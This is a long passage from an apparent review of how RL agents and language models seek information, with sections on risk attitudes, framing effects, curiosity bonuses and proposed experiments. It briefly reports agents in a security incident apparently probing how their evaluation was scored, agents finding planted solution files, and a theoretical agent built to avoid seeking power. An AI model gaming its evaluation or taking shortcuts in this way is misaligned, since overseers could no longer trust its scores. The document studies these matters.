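Grau-Moya and colleagues changed an agent's attitude to ambiguity in two steps. They first trained an *ensemble* of 20 agents on red, white and green marbles. The agents' estimates agreed for familiar urns but differed for urns with marbles they had never seen. The researchers then added blue marbles and trained another agent to act on the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates. When later shown urns with yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and this agent, it avoided them if blue marbles had brought poor rewards and sought them out if blue marbles had brought good ones.

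The researchers repeated the ambiguity training in a small room scattered with marbles. Agents that had been rewarded well for picking up unfamiliar marbles picked up more of a new grey kind than agents that had been rewarded poorly for it. The first group had learned to expect reward from unfamiliar things, though someone who saw only the test might call them curious. The test does not show how they would treat grey marbles after many had given no reward.

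### Whether looking stays fixed when risk attitude changes

In a version where the agents couldn't see into the urns, they had 20 draws to learn what was inside. Agents trained to be risk-neutral or risk-averse always drew from the uniform urn first. In the ambiguity experiment, agents chose the uniform urn first under every setting and differed only afterwards. This suggests that an experimenter can change an agent's attitude to uncertainty without changing how it looks for information.

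The risk-neutral agent's first draw is a good sign of useful looking. If training used the three colours equally often, a first draw from either urn was green a third of the time. One marble reveals everything about the uniform urn but only a little about the mixed one, and the agent could use what it learned in the 19 remaining draws.

The evidence is weaker for the other agents. Negative tilting lowered the mixed urn's reward in training, so risk-averse agents had another reason to start with the uniform one. Positive tilting raised the mixed urn's reward, and Grau-Moya and colleagues don't report the same fixed first choice for risk-seeking agents. Even where the first choice never changed, the agents may have placed different values on the information. To detect this, an experiment would have to vary how much reward the agents must give up for it. The agents could also use every signal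 the experiments offered.

Later work gives a reason to doubt that the two will stay separate. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, produce exploration without a bonus by scoring a policy on the best of *M* tries rather than a single try. Suppose one of two levers pays 1 and the other pays 0, with a 75 per cent chance that the second is the one that pays. With one try, the best policy always pulls the second lever. With two tries, the best policy pulls it 75 per cent of the time on each try, which raises the chance of finding the paying lever at least once from 75 to 81 per cent.

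The same rule makes the agent favour variance. In another of their examples, one lever always gives a reward of 2, and the other averages only 1 but may turn out to be worth much more. If the second lever is worth 10 with probability one tenth and otherwise nothing, the best policy for two tries pulls it 31 per cent of the time. If it is worth 4 with probability one quarter, the best policy pulls it 25 per cent of the time. With a single try, the best policy would never pull it in either case. Variance is useful when the agent can keep the better of two results, much as it is when the agent can swap a ticket. An observer who watched single pulls would see the agent accept a worse average for a chance at a large prize, and might mistake this for risk-seeking.

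Nishimori and colleagues let the number of tries take fractional values, and in a set of small video games their agent did best at about 1.2 to 1.4. Raising this number increases both exploration and the apparent taste for risk, so an engineer can't use it to change only one of them. But when the agent already knows what reward each lever gives, the best policy is to pull the better lever every time, whatever the number of tries.

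### Curiosity stored in a reward

In the methods so far, whatever the agent learns about exploring is part of its policy. Training can also store that knowledge in a reward function, which can then train other agents to explore. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, built a system with two levels of learning. At the lower level, a new agent started with random behaviour and learned to maximise an *intrinsic reward* produced by a separate network. The agent never trained on the task reward. At the upper level, the system adjusted the network so that agents trained on its rewards would earn more task reward over their whole lives.

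In one test, the agent had 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for returning to it. Hand-designed bonuses for rare or surprising places kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

A test with three objects shows that the network learned to encourage exploration only where the information could be useful. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each agent. The network directed agents to A and C in turn and then to whichever was better. It discouraged them from touching B, although B's value was just as uncertain as C's, because B could never be better than C and learning its value was therefore useless. A bonus for information gain would have sent every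 agent to B at least once.

The upper level of this system thus valued information only for its use, while the agents it trained were rewarded directly for looking. Singh and colleagues gave a similar account of how evolution might have produced curiosity. Zheng and colleagues showed that the learned reward could also train agents that were not used in learning it, including some with reversed controls and some with a different learning algorithm. The reward network needed a record of the agent's whole life to reward exploration well. It performed much worse when given only the current step, which did not show whether the agent had already found what it needed.

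Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for short programs that would make agents curious. They generated about 52,000 candidates with at most seven operations each, tested half of them, and kept those whose agents visited the most squares in a grid. The best-scoring program trained a network to guess the agent's action from the state that followed, and rewarded the agent when the network's guesses for the states before and after a move were very different. The best programs did about as well as published methods at training simulated walking and hopping robots.

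A second search, this time for high task reward in a lunar-landing game, found a rule for combining curiosity with the task. When the intrinsic reward *i* is small, the rule is close to

$$\hat r_t\approx\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,i_t+\frac{t}{T}\,r_t$$

where *r* is the task reward, *t* the current step and *T* the length of the agent's life. Curiosity dominates at the start and has nearly gone by the end. But this rule follows the clock, whereas the network of Zheng and colleagues responded to what the agent had found. An agent trained with the clock-based rule would still receive reward for exploring if it found everything useful early, and would receive less and less if it was slow.

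### When unexplored places resemble the goal

Agents can also explore without any external reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method in which the agent gets a single goal, such as a location in a maze, and no signal of progress. One part of the agent, the critic, represents each state as a list of numbers and learns to place states close together if one tends to lead to the other. The other part, the actor, uses these representations to choose actions that should lead to the goal.

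Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if the critic has learned its task well, the actor in effect maximises a reward for being in states whose representations resemble the goal's. At the start, almost all states resemble the goal in this way. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, the critic learns to tell them apart, and they resemble the goal less. Unvisited places still resemble it, so the agent moves on to them. Once the agent finds the goal, states along the successful route resemble it more, and the agent keeps using that route.

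They tested this account by interfering with the representations. When they gave the agent an imaginary goal that existed nowhere, it explored all four rooms of a maze, and each room stopped resembling the goal as the agent explored it. When they made a patch of floor look like the goal, the agent often detoured to it, even on trips where it also reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another route.

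This agent seeks out new places because it represents them as similar to its goal. It has no term for information, and it should stop looking when familiar places no longer resemble the goal. An observer who saw only its behaviour could easily mistake it for an agent that wants to know what is in each room. The edited patch gives much better evidence, because it changed what the agent was drawn to without making the maze less familiar. The method applies only to agents whose representations experimenters can change, and Bastankhah and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks.

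### When looking stops paying

All these methods can produce agents that look when looking is useful, but it is unresolved whether those agents keep looking when it no longer helps. Training can teach an agent to stop a search. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which a language-model agent could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Before training, it inspected all 14 at a total cost of 134 and ended with a loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections that cost 27, chose the same option and made 66.29. But every inspection in this task could in principle have revealed a better option, so the agent learned when a useful kind of inspection had become too expensive. An agent could learn this and still pay for information that it could never use.

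A setting from *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could test this with little change. An agent in that setting takes a penalty each time it observes a reward, so it has no reason to observe the reward of a state it can't avoid. Suppose that in each episode the agent must cross one shared square and then choose between two branches. The square and each branch hide a reward of 1 or 0, with even odds and a new draw every episode. For a penalty of 0.1, the agent can see one of these rewards before it moves. Looking at a branch raises the expected reward from the choice by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, while looking at the shared square doesn't raise the expected reward at all.

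The experimenter would train one group of agents that could inspect only the branches, and a second group that could also inspect the shared square. The second group would be penalised 0.1 for every useless look, so those agents should learn to avoid useless looks. The first group would never have the option of a useless look, so its training record would fit both an agent that values only usefulness, like agent X, and one that also likes to know, like agent Y.

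The experimenter would then stop training and offer both groups the shared square with penalties of several sizes. If the first group refused from the start, its agents would have learned something about when looking helps, not just to look. If they accepted at first and stopped after some episodes, their memory would have corrected an overly general policy, as a defender of the usefulness view would predict. If they kept accepting, the experimenter could test whether they wanted to know or were repeating a habit by offering an unrelated fact, a blank card and a second look at a result already on display. Resuming training with the shared square available would then show how many penalties it takes to remove the behaviour.

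## What language-model agents show

A *language-model agent* is a language model that takes actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reads the result before it acts again. Retraining a large language model with and without looks at useless information would be very expensive, so researchers mostly study finished models whose training they did not control. They have measured these models' attitudes to risk, their use of helpful information and some behaviour that resembles curiosity, but usually in separate experiments.

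### Attitudes to risk

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. In each task, the model rated the danger and then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. Asking for the rating separately should distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that tolerates it.

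Most of the models were consistent when they met the same situation again. For a given danger rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action 99.7 per cent of the time on average, GPT-5.2 87.7 per cent and Grok 4 80.3 per cent. Five of the six models also kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The agreement is perfect only when Sun and colleagues leave out Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Luck is still unlikely to explain it, because if the orders were random, there would be less than one chance in 2,000 that dropping one of the six models would leave the other five in the same order in all three tasks.

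The danger ratings are a weak point because a model that tends to give high ratings will look bolder than one that takes the same actions but gives lower ratings. The tasks also don't test whether a model prefers a gamble or a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average payoff, which is how decision theory defines risk attitude.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) comes closer to that definition. Twelve models chose between assets with different expected returns and standard deviations, for example 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 against 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. A model answers with a single letter, after computing a score for each letter, called a *logit*. The probability of each answer follows the Horizon Task's formula, with the gap between logits replacing the gap in value, and the *temperature*, a setting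 that controls how random the output is, replacing decision noise. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly in models whose internals they could inspect, and estimated the gaps in closed models from repeated choices. All twelve were risk-averse, some much more than others.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less uniform results from five older models. The models saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 per cent of their points even when the odds were only six to four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked more than 60 per cent, GPT-4o generally less than 50 and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30. Li and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as risk-averse and the other three as risk-seeking.

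However, high stakes are weak evidence of risk-seeking. In the usual version of this game, a correct bet wins as much as a wrong one loses, so a risk-neutral player stakes as much as possible whenever the odds are favourable. The low stakes of GPT-4o and Gemini fit Buchanan and Foster's result. The other three models may have been close to risk-neutral in this game, or may treat bets on boxes differently from investments.

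### When the presentation changes the choice

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the models' choices followed the rules of a stable preference. The models almost always rejected an asset with both a lower return and a higher risk, and their rankings contained no cycles. They did worse when the experimenters changed something that should not matter. Moving an asset within the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third asset that was clearly worse than one of the first two could change the strength of the model's preference between the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability changes what a model chooses only when the model is nearly indifferent.

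Unfortunately, a test of what a signal is worth looks for exactly that point, the price at which the agent is as likely to buy as to refuse. Write the gap between the logits for looking and not looking as κ(*v* − *p*) + *b*, where *v* is what the look is worth to the model, *p* is the price, κ turns points into logits and *b* is the effect of the presentation. With the temperature at any setting, the model buys half the time when

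$$p=v+\frac{b}{\kappa}$$

A presentation that changes only κ makes choices sharper or noisier, and the price stays at *v* if *b* is zero. A presentation that changes *b* moves the price. For example, suppose κ is 0.2, and *b* is 0.6 when looking is the first option on the menu and −0.6 when it is the second. Agent X, which values only usefulness, would then pay up to 3 for an unusable draw with the first menu and would need a payment of 3 to look with the second. An experimenter who used only the first menu would wrongly report that Agent X is mildly curious.

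Averaging over the two menus gives the correct answer, zero, because their orders are mirror images. Descriptions are harder to balance. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a classic problem and described its outcomes first as lives saved and then as deaths. One option saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Across four topics, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84 per cent of the time when outcomes were worded as gains and 5 per cent when they were worded as losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed least, from 97 to 70 per cent.

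Reading more before choosing did not reliably make the models less sensitive to wording. When they could open four cards with details about the options, the difference between wordings fell from 62 percentage points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so what they said may explain part of GPT-4.1's improvement.

A preference ranks outcomes, so it should predict an agent's choices however those outcomes are described. Llama 4 Maverick would count as risk-averse in a test about lives saved and as risk-seeking in a test about lives lost, and averaging the two results would not describe its behavior on either test. Calling the model "risk-averse" therefore describes only how it answers one kind of question, though that may still be useful to someone who will always ask that kind.

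When a model's choices change with the wording of a test, what can be concluded depends on the size of the change. If a model would pay 8 for an unusable draw under one wording and 6 under another, it has an intrinsic information preference whose strength is uncertain. If it would pay 3 under one and −3 under the other, there is no good reason to say it has such a preference. People's choices also change with wording, so this inconsistency doesn't distinguish models from people, but it limits what can be inferred from a single version of a test.

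This criticism applies only partly to the findings of Sun and colleagues. They repeated identical situations, which reveals little about the effect of rewording, but five models kept their order across a drone scenario and an investment portfolio scenario, which describe risk very differently. A model's rank could be stable even if a change of wording made all the models bolder. However, its rank isn't a reliable guide to how much it will pay for a signal.

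### Whether models look enough

Most experiments on information in language models ask whether the models find what would help them. Reward alone is a poor measure of this, since an agent that spends its time looking may earn little while it does so. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, therefore told eleven models to gather information about where the most valuable balls were in a set of connected rooms. After each episode, an algorithm calculated the highest score that anyone could earn using only what the model had found. This splits the reward that the model missed into two parts:

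$$R^*-R=\underbrace{(R^*-R^{\sigma})}_{\text{exploration gap}}+\underbrace{(R^{\sigma}-R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

Here *R*\* is the highest possible score, *R*^σ is the algorithm's score, and *R* is the model's score. The exploration gap is the reward the model misses because it hasn't found it, and the exploitation gap is the reward the model gave up while looking.

Only three of the eleven models explored better than a program that moved at random. In the last episode in the rooms, the random program had an exploration gap of 32 per cent of the possible reward. GPT-4o had a gap of 30 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 29 per cent, neither reliably better than random. Mistral Large and o1-mini had much smaller gaps, at 7 and 6 per cent. The weaker models kept going back to rooms where they had already found good balls.

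These models were told to explore, so their failures are better evidence about skill than about motive. A second prompt told the models to explore but didn't mention the task. With that prompt, Mistral Large gave up more reward while exploring, but its exploration gap stayed about the same. Measuring its desire for information by the reward it sacrificed would therefore give a different result for each prompt.

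In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play *Little Alchemy 2*, where players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. People found 42 elements on average in 500 attempts. GPT-4o found 35, two Llama models found 25 and 9, and o1 found 177. The game is public, so o1 may have known some combinations from its training data, but it also repeated failed combinations less often.

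GPT-4o and the Llama models tended to pick elements they had seldom used. People also considered what an element might lead to, preferring "human", which can lead to 83 new elements, to "alien", which can lead to one. The models' preference for seldom-used elements resembles an exploration bonus but could come from randomness, because it grew stronger at higher temperatures, and a model whose output is more random will try more unfamiliar elements whether or not it values them. Pan and colleagues searched the larger Llama model for a component that tracked how unfamiliar each element was. When they switched it off, the model failed to make valid moves most of the time, so the component did much more than make unfamiliar elements attractive.

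In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, however, all five models did better than people. Players drew cards from four decks and had to discover which ones paid best in the long run. With only four decks and a payout on every draw, an agent can learn what it needs without deliberately seeking it. The agents trained by Rentschler and Roberts may have learned about their levers in a similar way.

The models in these three studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Grams and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning explored better. The strongest results came from o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, so newer models may well explore better.

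### Leaving the answer unread

A model that explores well may still ignore what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two sets of programming and system-administration tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, the help page listed a command that would return the complete solution.

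| Set of tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning further trained on particular tasks. The solutions would have been very useful. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b completed 40.5 per cent of tasks without them and only 43.1 per cent with them available, because it used the command in about one run in 200, even though the help page appeared in almost every run.

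An agent may leave a solution unopened because it has learned not to cheat, regardless of how much it values information. Some of the results are hard to explain this way. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a tool for editing files, the agents became less likely to open a solution they had come across, although the tool should not affect whether opening it is cheating. They suggest that agents with the tool fall back on familiar routines and examine their surroundings less. More reasoning made agents more likely to open the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest.

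Training also affected how often the agent used the solution command. In AppWorld, a version of Command A trained on AppWorld tasks used it in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for a version trained on a wider range of tasks. Narrow training may teach an agent a procedure that doesn't require exploring the environment.

Engländer and colleagues call what these agents lack *environmental curiosity*, but the information the agents ignored was useful. An agent that calculated the value of information correctly would have opened the file, and so would one that just wanted to know what was in it. The result therefore counts against both descriptions of these three models, all released in 2025. The experiments described below test newer models on different tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would open the file.

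### Paying for evidence

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a model will give up for a signal. It tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had to decide whether to launch a system, such as a medical or fraud-detection tool, immediately or inspect a safety report first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the report used up 0, 10, 30 or 60 points and had a 10, 40 or 70 per cent chance of revealing a problem.

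These numbers make it possible to work out what inspecting is worth. If every undiscovered problem causes a failure, launching blind has an expected payoff of 100 − 250*p*, where *p* is the chance of a problem. A model that inspects can cancel when it finds one and expects 100 − 100*p*. The difference is 150*p*:

| Chance of a problem | Value of inspecting | Prices at which a risk-neutral agent gains by inspecting |
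|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 0 and 10 |
| 40% | 60 | 0, 10 and 30 (indifferent at 60) |
| 70% | 105 | 0, 10, 30 and 60 |

An agent that followed this table would inspect half the time when the chance of a problem was 10 per cent and every time when it was 70 per cent. Over that range, Sonnet 4.6's inspection rate rose the most, from 60 to 81 per cent. GPT-5.5's rose from 60 to 74 per cent and o3's from 40 to 53 per cent, while Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected. The assumption behind the table is doubtful for minor problems, and the models' inspection rates did depend strongly on how serious a problem would be. As the possible severity rose from negligible to high, o3's rate rose from 15 to 89 per cent.

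The models did buy less evidence as its price rose. In 50 scenarios, all four always inspected when inspecting was free. At a price of 60, Opus 4.8 inspected 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 33 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 32 per cent and o3 18 per cent. Adding that inspecting would create a duty to fix any problem, and might delay or cancel the launch, raised the rate to 96 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 55 per cent for GPT-5.5. This addition should have made inspecting less attractive to an agent that cared only about points. Tafveez suggests that mentioning duties made inspecting look like standard procedure. Whatever the reason, how much these models will pay for evidence depends on the wording, as do their choices between gambles.

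Opus 4.8's willingness to pay 60 has at least three possible explanations. The model may be risk-averse and want to avoid losing 150, it may have learned in training to check before acting, or it may want to know. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the evidence could always change what the model did next, and Tafveez did not measure the models' attitudes to risk.

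Chandramouli and Gernand measured risky choices and information choices in the same models, but their design reveals little about why the models sought information. The models opened an average of between 3.98 and 4.00 cards out of a possible four. Opening cards carried no penalty, the cards were relevant to the choice that followed, and the experimenters asked again if a model didn't name one, so a model with no interest in the cards themselves would have opened just as many.

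### Questions, judgements and self-chosen goals

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, looked for curiosity in the questions that assistants asked users in four collections of conversations. They classified between 17 and 28 per cent of the questions as curiosity-oriented, meaning that they probed causes, assumptions or alternatives. The others mostly asked for details of the task or kept the conversation going. Human checkers agreed with 92 per cent of the automatic labels for whether a question was curious.

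One of the four collections contains replies that people wrote, and the others are older chat logs, so the figures don't describe current models. The researchers also didn't rule out usefulness as a reason for asking, since an answer can help an assistant write a better reply. Some questions in the curious category, such as "What assumptions are you making?", may be there to make the user think, as when a teacher asks a question she already knows the answer to. Borah and colleagues use the word curiosity only for the observable behaviour and don't attribute an inner state to the models.

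In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked eleven open-weight models whether each of 142 short arguments provided information worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives, such as learning about views on compulsory voting. The score was the probability that the model assigned to "Yes". For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. All the models rated it worth pursuing when the objective was to discuss multi-party systems. When the objective was about opposing collectivism, three models gave it scores of 0.97 or more, and the three Qwen models gave it scores of about zero.

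The models judged usefulness in a loose sense, for an objective that involved no definite decision. They rated the information for someone else's purpose and gave up nothing to receive it, so their scores are judgements about relevance and don't show what the models would seek for themselves.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) went furthest towards removing outside rewards. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions to brew and tried to work out its recipe. The 175 human participants received no extra payment for learning recipes and did not know that a test would follow, but they still tended to explore and gradually learn different potions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Most either found one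 recipe and kept brewing it or performed surprisingly badly. Asking models to reason step by step made only a limited difference, and the conclusion held when GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen version as the people.

A model that brews the same potion repeatedly may have taken success as its goal. The game reported success or failure after every attempt, and a model trained to complete tasks might treat these reports as a score. Learning about a recipe could also help a player succeed on later turns, so the game did not remove the usefulness of information. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these models have a strong general drive to learn whatever they can, because such a drive should have led them to try the other five potions.

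Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would not call any current language-model agent curious. They reserve the word for a system that predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions in order to improve them, and keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context. They argue that current agents only vary what they sample from a fixed network. Their requirement concerns how an agent works internally, but an intrinsic information preference concerns what the agent chooses, so an agent with a fixed network could fail their requirement and still give up reward every time to see a draw it cannot use.

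Real incidents are even harder to interpret than experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents in a July security incident seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand how their evaluation was scored. An agent that understands the scoring can use that knowledge to score higher, so the motive may have been entirely instrumental. An agent's own explanation may not settle what its motive was. Tafveez found that models often cited the probability of a problem as a reason for their choice even when changing that probability made little difference, and seldom mentioned features of the wording that did change their choice.

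### A trial with the ticket

None of these studies offers a model the chance to buy a signal it cannot use and also measures the model's attitude to risk. No such study appears to have been published, although new work comes out so quickly that one would be easy to miss. The ticket would make it possible to run one at low cost.

The model would start with 20 points and a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 100. It could pay to see one of the four signals from the earlier test (the useful draw, the unusable draw, the unrelated coin and the random digit) or a blank card. Prices would run from 0 to 20 in six steps. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) used a similar method, offering six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as a longer wait, and fitting a curve to find where each model switched from refusing to accepting. For the useful draw, the top price and the starting balance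 would have to be higher, since even agent X would pay 25.

Each offer needs eight presentations, combining two menu orders (looking first or second), two descriptions of the price (a payment for looking or a reward for not looking), and two paraphrases. In the reward version, the model starts with 15 points and receives 5 if it leaves the draw hidden. The final totals are the same as when it starts with 20 and can pay 5 to look. If every presentation of every offer runs 25 times, each in a new conversation, the trial takes 6,000 choices per model, about three times as many as Chandramouli and Gernand collected, and the purchase rate at each price has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

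The same eight presentations would be used to measure risk attitude. The model would choose between the ticket and sure amounts from 20 to 80. In some conversations it would see the result of the draw at once, and in others only at the end. Comparing the two certainty equivalents with the price of the unrelated coin would help separate a preference for early resolution from a wish to know.

Deciding why the model should want points is harder. If the instructions tell it to earn as many as possible, a refusal to buy the unusable draw may show only that it follows instructions. If they give no goal, it may guess at one. The experimenter should run both versions. A model that buys the draw only when it has no stated goal has a preference that a simple instruction can override. One that keeps buying after being told to maximise points either has a stronger preference or misunderstands the offer.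 It may also distrust the offer. In *Cash or Comfort?*, some models called it suspicious that anyone would offer them money without requiring any wait, and a reward for leaving a card unturned may seem suspicious to them too.

If a model puts a higher price on the unusable draw than on the blank card in all eight presentations, that would be good evidence of an intrinsic information preference. If the difference changes sign with the wording, the experimenter should report the wording effect and make no claim about a preference. Comparing models would add little about the link to risk, because with only twelve models, the correlation between risk aversion and the price of the draw would have to be about 0.58 or more to be distinguishable from chance. Varying the prize and the odds within each model, as in the earlier test, would be more informative.

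Language models learn from text by people who want their exam results early, so a model might pay to learn the result of a draw because a person in the story would. Such purchases would still count as an intrinsic preference for information. To test how strong this preference is, the experimenter could offer the model 50 tickets in a row in one conversation, show it its falling balance, and count how many unusable results it buys before it stops.

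## What the distinction changes for controlling information seeking

If the trial with the ticket shows that a model buys results it cannot use, its designer may want to prevent this. The most direct way is to charge the model a fee for each look, in points it cares about. Agent Y, which adds 8 for knowing, looks whenever a signal's usefulness plus 8 exceeds its price. A fee of 8 cancels the addition, so Y then makes the same looks as agent X, which values only usefulness, would make without a fee. If the designer mistakes X for Y and charges it the same fee, X gives up every look that would have gained it less than 8.

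### Choosing the fee

The two mistakes can do equal harm. Suppose each look uses 10 points' worth of computing, and the usefulness of the available looks is spread evenly from 0 to 25 points. Without a fee, Y takes every look worth more than 2 points and loses an average of 4 points on each one worth less than 10. With the fee, X skips the looks worth between 10 and 18 points, each of which would have gained it 4 points on average. Either mistake affects 8 looks in 25 and loses 1.28 points per available look on average.

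A designer who thinks that X and Y are equally likely should charge 4. Each agent then makes half as many mistakes as it would under the fee suited to the other agent, and each mistake is half as bad on average, so the loss is 0.32 for either agent. With a fee of 0 or 8, the average loss would be 0.64. In this example, the best fee is 8 times the probability that the agent is Y.

A flat fee works for Y because Y likes every new fact equally. An agent that likes information at 8 points per bit needs a fee of 8 points for the draw but only 1.50 for the clerk's tip. For an agent with a timing preference, the fee must increase with how much of the agent's own uncertainty the signal resolves. The table shows the fee that cancels this preference in a Kreps-Porteus agent that squares its averages, has linear utility and holds 50 points as well as the ticket.

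| Unusable signal | Fee that cancels the preference |
|---|---|
| The draw, for a prize of 100 | 13.4 |
| The clerk's tip, for a prize of 100 | 3.2 |
| The draw, for a prize of 10 | 0.2 |
| A coin toss unrelated to the ticket | 0 |

With a flat fee of 8, this agent would still buy the first signal and pay far too much for useful versions of the others. An agent that prefers late resolution needs a subsidy rather than a fee. If its second function takes the square root, someone would have to pay it 6.25 to look at the draw for a prize of 100.

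A fee changes an agent's behavior without changing its preferences. If the fee lapses, or Y finds a source that the designer doesn't charge for, Y will go back to looking at useless information. Language models may also respond to how a fee is described, as Tafveez's models did when the same inspection was presented with a mention of duties.

### Limits and short horizons

A designer can also limit the number of looks, shorten the period in which findings can be useful, or change the agent's attitude to risk. The next table shows the most that each of three agents would pay for the useful draw and for the unusable draw. Each agent holds 50 points, and prices in the second row are in addition to the fee.

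| Change | Agent X | Agent Y | Prefers early resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 and 0 | 33 and 8 | 28.2 and 13.4 |
| Fee of 8 per look | 17 and refuses | 25 and 0 | 20.2 and 5.4 |
| Period ends before the ticket pays | 0 and 0 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Square-root utility for points | 23.4 and 0 | 31.4 and 8 | 25 and 6.7 |

Limiting the number of looks works better on Y than one might expect. Adding 8 to the value of every look doesn't change their order, so Y takes the most useful looks first, as X does, and then uses any that remain on useless ones. An agent that values information by the bit may waste looks from the start. Given one look, it will choose the unrelated coin over a useful tip from the clerk if it values a bit at more than about 15 points.

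Blocking a source works whatever the agent's motive for seeking information from it. But the designer has to know in advance that the source contains nothing useful, which is hard for the same reason that nobody could have listed the buried treasure.

Shortening the period over which Y counts rewards won't curb its curiosity. Suppose a look loses 5 points and then brings in 1 point per step. X looks if it counts the next 30 steps, but not if it counts only three. Y looks in both cases because it gets its 8 points immediately. The shorter period therefore prevents X's useful look without reducing Y's curiosity. In a learned agent, it may not prevent even useful looking, since Rentschler and Roberts's agents still explored levers when training gave no credit for later episodes.

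A designer may want a short horizon for other reasons. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a theoretical agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Anything the agent changed outside the room would come too late to earn it reward, so under their assumptions it eventually has no reason to seek power there. It also has no reason to learn anything that would help only in later episodes, so they had to give it a separate way to explore.

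### Capping a curiosity bonus

A designer who controls training can limit curiosity earlier, by limiting the bonus that encourages it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, did this while training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths problems. The model received a reward for its final answer and a bonus for writing a response that it had itself considered unlikely:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\Big)$$

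Here *r* is the task reward and *B* is the response's average surprise per token, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The number α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and ω changes its weight during training. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ equal to 2 and ω to 1. With the bonus, right answers earn between 1 and 1.5 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5, so an unusual wrong answer can never earn more than an ordinary right one.

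The cap wasn't enough to make the bonus helpful. The model averaged 48.2 on four sets of maths problems both without a bonus and with one whose weight stayed constant. When the weight fell during training, the average was 48.7 and 49.7 for two gradual schedules, and 50.6 for one that kept the bonus high and then dropped it abruptly. These differences are modest and come from a single small model, but they support removing the bonus before training ends.

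Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of future reward. The estimates agreed more as training went on, so this bonus shrank without a schedule. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6.

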